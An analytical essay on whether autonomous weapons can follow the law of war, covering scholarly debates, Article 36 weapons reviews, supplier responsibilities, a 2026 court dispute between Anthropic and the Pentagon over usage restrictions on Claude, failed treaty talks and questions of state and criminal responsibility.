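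Schwarz and Renic call Heller's belief that machines will comply with the law "an article of faith" and question his evidence. One of his figures, a success rate of nearly 95 per cent in identifying weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. In his rejoinder, Heller agrees that corporate claims need scepticism. But he argues that machines will be easier to improve than soldiers, because an army can run a machine through far more exercises and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death.

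Bo points out that there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, so there is no benchmark for comparing machines with them. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decision-making under stress and that armies have figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. But Bo's point is a problem for Heller's standard, because a state that does not know how often its soldiers break the law cannot show that a machine breaks it less often.

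Bo also denies that human and machine errors can be cleanly separated. People label the data from which a targeting system learns, and the system then influences what its operators decide, which makes it harder to say who is to blame. She cites aviation accidents in which the pilots were blamed even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Heller argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so machines are a concern only if they widen this gap in accountability. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable and that the law should change to close it.

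### Disagreements about the nature of the law

If AI systems complied perfectly with the law of war, their error rates would no longer be in dispute, but people would still disagree about what compliance requires. In his rejoinder, Heller says the law has a "machine logic" in that it sorts people and objects into opposing categories, such as combatant and civilian, mostly by visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he shows it. Heller thinks soldiers can follow the law because it seldom requires them to work out what someone is thinking. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as one involving two boys with toy guns.

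Bo holds that distinction and proportionality require evaluating the context as well as recognizing objects. Schwarz and Renic go further, arguing that the law presupposes an agent who understands what killing means and can take responsibility for it, so a machine would remain outside the law even if its results were faultless. Eggert starts from a similar idea, that the law was written with humans in mind, but concludes that machines need stricter rules.

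Heller is more convincing about recognizing uniforms than about judging proportionality. The examples in his rejoinder mostly concern telling one kind of person or object from another, and no visible sign shows how many civilian deaths destroying a truck would justify. However, Schwarz and Renic do not identify a rule in the Protocol that a machine with faultless results would break. Their claim is about what the law presupposes, and it is hard to test against the text.

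Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the law of war has no explicit rule requiring human control, and look for one in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, expressed doubts about autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement. It said states should not put them into operation unless their use had been shown to respect the right to life. When the two bodies of law conflict in battle, the law of war usually prevails. But Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the law of war does not address human control, so human rights law can fill the gap, as other scholars have argued it does for privacy. If they are right, the drone could follow the law of war perfectly and still be unlawful. They admit that the Committee raised questions without settling them, and that states may not accept the argument.

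### Disagreements about the value of a human decision

Heller presses his critics on whether they would still reject autonomous weapons that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Their answers show whether their objections depend on facts. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of these weapons, says fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them. Shany and Shereshevsky might accept the machines if the improvement were large enough. Alex Leveringhaus, whose work they draw on, says one could oppose even a "technologically perfect Killer Robot". Heller complains that Schwarz and Renic sometimes reject the comparison with soldiers and sometimes predict that machines will do worse.

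Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who thinks it worse to be killed by a machine than to be killed by mistake, but he does not share that view. He aims to minimise civilian casualties and unnecessary suffering among combatants, and he considers compliance with the law the best way to do that. By that measure, the lawful killing of the driver hardly counts as a loss. Heller even thinks that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane, since the driver, for example, might get dressed and deliver the ammunition.

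Heller also points out that armies have long used weapons that leave no chance to show mercy at the last moment. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers often fire into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that a person who understands what it means to kill still fires these weapons, and that AI systems will choose among far more kinds of target with far more autonomy. Heller's examples show that armies already accept many killings in which nobody could relent at the last moment, but something might still be lost if the remaining killings became like these.

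The hope of mercy may not always comfort someone about to die. Heller quotes Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a victim might suffer more from knowing that a human killer could take pity but will not. Shany and Shereshevsky value the hope itself, but they give no evidence that people in the driver's position would rather face a soldier than a drone.

Their view of decision-support systems also raises doubts about how much a human decision is worth. They do not extend their objection to these systems, because an officer can still decline a recommendation, even under heavy pressure to approve it. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on the Pentagon's Project Maven in which operators could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If the driver were one of those targets, an officer could still spare him, but might not learn in 45 seconds that he was bathing.

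## Who decides what the machine takes the law to be

An officer with 45 seconds to look at the driver still applies their own understanding of the law, and the officer at the next screen may understand it differently. Armies have long tolerated such differences. A soldier who sees a white flag can decide then whether it means surrender or a request to talk, and the decision applies only to that flag. With a drone, someone has to settle the question before it takes off, and every copy of the drone will apply the same answer.

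Somebody therefore has to settle on one reading of each disputed rule, which requires authority over the people it will bind. Somebody should also check that the machine applies that reading, which requires access to the machine and independence from whoever built it. There are four candidates for these jobs.

| Candidate | What it controls now | What it has reason to want | Who could correct it |
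|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying state | Purchases, orders, weapons reviews | Freedom to fight, but also lawful conduct and restraint by its enemies | Its own courts and parliament, its allies, occasionally an international court |
| Supplier | Training data, thresholds, tests, the terms it offers | Sales, reputation, sometimes its own principles | Its customer and national law |
| States acting jointly | The text of any new treaty | Limits on rivals that cost little themselves | Any member that withholds consent |
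| Independent body | Almost nothing | Its reputation and its funding | The states that set it up |

### The deploying state and its weapons reviews

The deploying state is in the strongest position to decide which interpretation of the law the machine follows. It buys the machine and writes the orders, and the law of war binds it directly. Unless a court has jurisdiction, the state also decides what its own obligations mean. It wants to win, which favours loose readings. But it also wants to keep its soldiers out of court and its civilians safe from retaliation, which favours stricter ones.

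The main legal check on a state's choice of weapons is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself. Article 36 sets no procedure, does not require the state to publish the result, and gives outsiders no right to see it. The article does not bind states outside the Protocol, although Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the same duty arguably exists in customary law.

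Reviewers of an ordinary bomb can measure its accuracy and blast radius and ask whether anyone could use it lawfully. Reviewers of a drone with coded law also have to examine how the code interprets the law. Suppose the drone accepts up to five expected deaths for the ammunition truck. It passes if its own state's lawyers consider that limit correct, though another state's lawyers, who would accept no more than two, would fail it. A review can therefore catch a machine that departs from the state's own reading of the law, but it cannot show that the reading is more than a convenience for the state, as the apology test requires.

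Reviews also examine the weapon more than the way an army uses it. Assaad and Dorsey write that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They see the main problem in how armed forces use such systems, which can produce targets faster than anyone can properly examine them.

Decision-support software may not need a review at all. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) consider the related duty to choose means and methods of attack that spare civilians. They argue that a system that only advises a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack, but that it could become a method if other weapons struck the targets it nominated with no further decision in between. If Article 36 follows the same logic, a state could avoid reviewing a system that shapes thousands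 of strikes by having an officer approve each one. Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to cover these systems too.

### Software that changes after the review

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can change after deployment, so Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review beforehand is no longer enough. Its purpose can change too, which they call "intention creep". Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators began using it for targeting after experimenting with it. Civilian software that an army adapts for war poses a similar problem, because its makers may have tested it for a very different use.

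Engineers might send the drone an update to help it recognise trucks under camouflage netting, without touching any legal rule. But the same parameters in a neural network can serve several tasks, so the update may also change how the drone classifies a man who holds his rifle by the barrel. Only new tests would reveal this, and they are expensive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone misclassifies fewer than one surrendering soldier in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent, realistic trials without an error (0.999^3,000 is about 0.05). A team that updates the drone every week would have to repeat all these trials weekly or accept weaker evidence.

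Assaad and Dorsey suggest continuous or repeated reviews. Someone would still have to decide which updates are significant, and engineers who want to ship an update are badly placed to do so. One possibility is a fixed set of legal test cases that the engineers never see. Any update that changed the drone's answers on those cases would trigger a full review, whatever the engineers had meant to change.

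### What suppliers settle by default

If the state does not say what the law requires of a machine, the company that builds it has to guess. Sari and Evans think this is happening in the United Kingdom. In the Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, the section on legal and ethical considerations has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The directive's passages on assurance, the process of showing that a system is fit for use, do not mention legal aspects. Meanwhile, the government has allocated more than £4 billion to autonomous systems and more than £1 billion to a network that links sensors to weapons so that forces can choose and attack targets faster.

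Sari and Evans give an example of what the ministry leaves open. A machine may have to verify a target to a "high level of certainty", but nobody has agreed whether that means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If a drone is built to minimise expected harm, a threshold of 0.72 implies that killing a civilian by mistake is about 2.6 times as bad as letting a fighter go, and a threshold of 0.98 implies that it is 49 times as bad. An engineer who picks one of these numbers to get through a product demonstration is making a decision that belongs to the government.

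British companies have no duty to ensure that what they sell complies with the law of war. The ministry may therefore discover a legal problem only after a company has finished the system. It would then have to pay for a redesign or deploy a weapon that might break the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to separate its legal obligations from its ethical principles, work out what both require of particular systems, and tell companies early.

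Diplomats and officials increasingly say that military AI should be "lawful by design". In a 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Goussac agree that design matters, because a company's choices about training data, thresholds and testing affect whether an army can use the product lawfully. But they warn that the slogan encourages governments to leave legal questions to their suppliers.

They doubt that suppliers are equipped for it. They found few references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic. This evidence is indirect, because a company can employ lawyers without advertising them, but it suggests that customers are not asking for legal expertise.

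They argue more broadly that compliance "cannot be engineered", because it depends on the system, how people use it, and where. A drone with embedded limits may still contribute to a violation if its operators send it somewhere it was not built for, or do not understand what it can and cannot do. For example, a drone tested against radars in a desert could apply its rules without error in a city and still kill people who are not lawful targets.

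This is a good argument against a company that claims to sell compliance. It is weaker against coded law used as one safeguard among several, because design can prevent some kinds of misuse. If the drone will not arm itself outside the desert, nobody can send it into the city by mistake. Someone would still have to draw the boundary and keep it up to date. Bruun and Goussac list law-following AI as a form of hard-coding, although O'Keefe and colleagues rejected hard-coding. But Bruun and Goussac's argument also applies to an agent that reads the law, because such an agent still relies on what its operators tell it.

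Assaad and Dorsey propose steps for each stage of a system's life. Planners would identify the legal obligations at the start. Designers would make the system explainable and auditable. Developers would make tests suited to AI part of the project, and operators would learn about their legal accountability as well as the controls. Before buying a system, governments would require companies to demonstrate compliance, and they would reject systems that cannot support lawful use.

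Assaad and Dorsey consider models that nobody can question about their reasoning ill-suited to military decisions. The design step would therefore probably exclude today's language models, including any treaty-following agent built on one, unless reviewers accepted the agent's written reasoning as an explanation. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that this reasoning may not match what produced the decision.

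All these proposals put the state in charge of the supplier. Bruun and Goussac insist on this because IHL applies primarily to states, and they want governments to test suppliers' claims independently. However, a supplier that does whatever its customer specifies won't stop a government that wants to break the law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier refused its government's terms. The case shows what can happen when a company and a state disagree about what a military model should do, although neither of the limits in dispute came from the law of war. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

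American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

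In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order came under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". Anthropic's limits were not utopian in Koskenniemi's sense, because the Pentagon had accepted them and had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million while they were in force. The Pentagon had since changed its mind, and a limit that the customer can negotiate away offers little protection against such a change.

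At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

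In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. "If the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command," she wrote, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, that it had denied the company a fair process, and that the designation before her violated the statute it relied on. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

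The federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, then upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statutes explain much of the difference. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

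The rulings also emphasise different limits. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with Claude. The Washington majority looked at the model itself and wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks" the company wishes to prevent (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use Claude's design to block functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Under this statute the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so he did not need to find bad intentions.

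Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the sort of danger the statute was meant to cover (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Suppose a company trains a drone's model to refuse attacks it considers disproportionate, and the Pentagon considers some of those attacks lawful. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon might argue that the company had built in a supply chain risk. A court might take a different view if the contract required the refusals. An American supplier would therefore be safer building a law-following agent that its government had ordered, and then the government would also have approved the agent's reading of the law.

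There is a serious case for giving the government the last word. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders need to know whether a system will work, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The supplier's case is that it may know better than its customer where the model fails. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare partly on these grounds, which do not require a company to judge the law better than the government does.

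Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the customer in practice decides what is lawful, and the supplier may be unable to see how the customer uses the product. Restrictions chosen by the supplier are not a dependable substitute for legal limits, because they follow the company's own concerns, which need not match the Protocol, and a government can turn to a competitor that does not impose them.

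Both rulings remained in force in November. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's order blocks the broader measures, and other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that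 the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request yet.

### What states can settle together

An interpretation of the law that several states agree on together is harder for any one of them to distort. Most states already accept that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life. Sari and Evans cite a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 that affirmed this, with 159 states in support and two opposed. States still disagree about what the law requires of these systems and whether the systems need new rules.

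The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were the main chance to settle some of this. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the group of governmental experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, open negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

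The Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia resisted stricter limits by dragging out the talks, which ran into the early hours of 21 November. It lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine is fighting a war in which such weapons matter, so its position is better evidence that states could accept such rules than a vote from a country that will never use the weapons.

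The conference settled on the two-year mandate instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Anews also reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how well states carry out the existing Convention.

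The supporters could negotiate outside the Convention. It has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states that called for negotiations in October are not members. States also went outside the Convention to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either ban, and they might stay out of this one too.

If supporters insist on the consent of every major military power, they may get a text that requires little more of those powers than they already do. If they go ahead without them, the rules may be stricter but will not bind the states whose machines matter most. In Koskenniemi's terms, the first outcome would be apology and the second utopia.

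A new agreement might also leave disputes over the existing rules unsettled. States could agree to keep autonomous weapons away from cities without agreeing on what "excessive" means. This would still be useful, because a limit on location is easier to code and check than a limit on disproportionate harm. For the vaguer rules, a small group of allies might make more progress. If their drones will fight on the same battlefield, they have reason to agree on a few hundred test cases, and on how many expected deaths attacking the truck would justify. An outsider could reasonably object that allies, who share interests as well as values, might agree on a loose reading.

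### An independent body

No independent body currently controls which interpretation of the law is coded into a weapon. The ICRC publishes interpretations that governments take seriously, but it cannot impose them. Courts usually hear a case long after the attack, if at all. The tribunal that Maas and Olasunkanmi propose does not exist.

Giving such a body the power to settle how the law is interpreted would mean persuading states to give up decisions they have so far kept for themselves. Asking it only to check machines would be easier. Bruun and Goussac suggest that governments could use trusted third parties to test suppliers' claims. A state could give the testers its answers to a set of cases like the truck, and they could report how often the drone's answers matched.

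Publishing the state's answers would be risky, because an enemy who learned that the drone never fires when it expects more than two civilian deaths could park every truck beside a house with a large family. So the testers would probably have to keep the answers confidential and publish only the match rate, perhaps with an opinion on whether the state's reading of the law falls within the range that other states accept. That opinion would be the most valuable part of the results and the part a government would most want to suppress.

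A testing body would have a reason to be lenient if governments paid for it and decided what it could see. If it depended on donors who oppose these weapons, it might insist on readings of the law that no armed force has accepted. States could correct it by changing its mandate or staff, but if they could do so too easily, it would no longer be independent.

### Whose act it was

Someone has to answer for what the machine does, no matter who decides which interpretation of the law it follows. Under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations.

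Attribution is fairly straightforward for soldiers. Armed forces are organs of the state, so the state is responsible for what they do in that capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A drone is not a member of the armed forces, so some people fear that nobody would be responsible for what it does.

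The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska rejects this fear as far as states are concerned. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), she argues that the state remains responsible because a commander has to authorise the weapon's deployment, and that decision is an act of the state. If a weapon could change its own rules of operation beyond any framework its makers had set, she proposes treating it as an agent of the state, much like a state organ. Maas and Olasunkanmi also want the existing rules to attribute an AI agent's conduct to its state. If an agent counts as an organ, the state would presumably be responsible even when the agent acted against its instructions, as it is when a soldier disobeys orders.

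For the same reasons, a government cannot escape responsibility by blaming its supplier. Even if a company chose the threshold that led the drone to fire, the government decided to use the drone. It may be able to sue the company under their contract, but it is still responsible to the people in the house.

For a state to be guilty, the conduct attributed to it must also breach the law, and the rules on attacks concern what people could reasonably expect. Sari and Evans show this with a hypothetical case from a British defence toolkit. An AI system recommends a strike based on wrong data about civilian movements, and the strike kills far too many civilians. If the commander expected no civilian harm, had good reason to trust the system and did everything feasible to verify the target, there was no violation. If the commander accepted the recommendation without knowing whether the system was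 reliable, that was "no better than flipping a coin" and broke the law. The toolkit calls the deaths a "tragic outcome", which would fit the first version but not the second.

Individual guilt is harder to establish, and Pacholska accepts that some military AI could cause difficulties here. Criminal courts ask what a particular person did and knew. Suppose the drone kills the man with the rifle while he is surrendering, because its program treats unknown as "no". The state's responsibility would depend on whether the attacker should have recognised his surrender. A prosecutor would have to find a person to charge:

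- The programmer chose the default months earlier, perhaps on instructions, and had no particular man in mind.
- The reviewer approved a drone that behaved well in tests.
- The commander relied on the review. Sari and Evans say commanders may do this, since they cannot be expected to test every system personally.

Each of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew. The usual rule for holding superiors liable does not clearly cover this case, because Article 86 of the Protocol deals with breaches by subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate in that sense. Assaad and Dorsey maintain that commanders remain responsible however autonomous the system is. That is true of the commander's own duties, such as verifying targets, but a prosecutor must still prove that the commander failed to carry them out.

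Courts also differ on what state of mind makes a person guilty. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who launched the drone after reading reports that it shoots surrendering men would face a serious risk of conviction at the tribunal but might be acquitted at the International Criminal Court.

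The state may therefore owe compensation for a killing in which nobody committed a crime. This already happens when soldiers make mistakes, but coded law could make the people behind a mistake easier to find. An army rarely has a record of why a lieutenant thought a man was not surrendering, but it could record who set the drone's default, who approved it and what test results they had seen. A prosecutor could then ask whether any of them knew how often the drone would be wrong.
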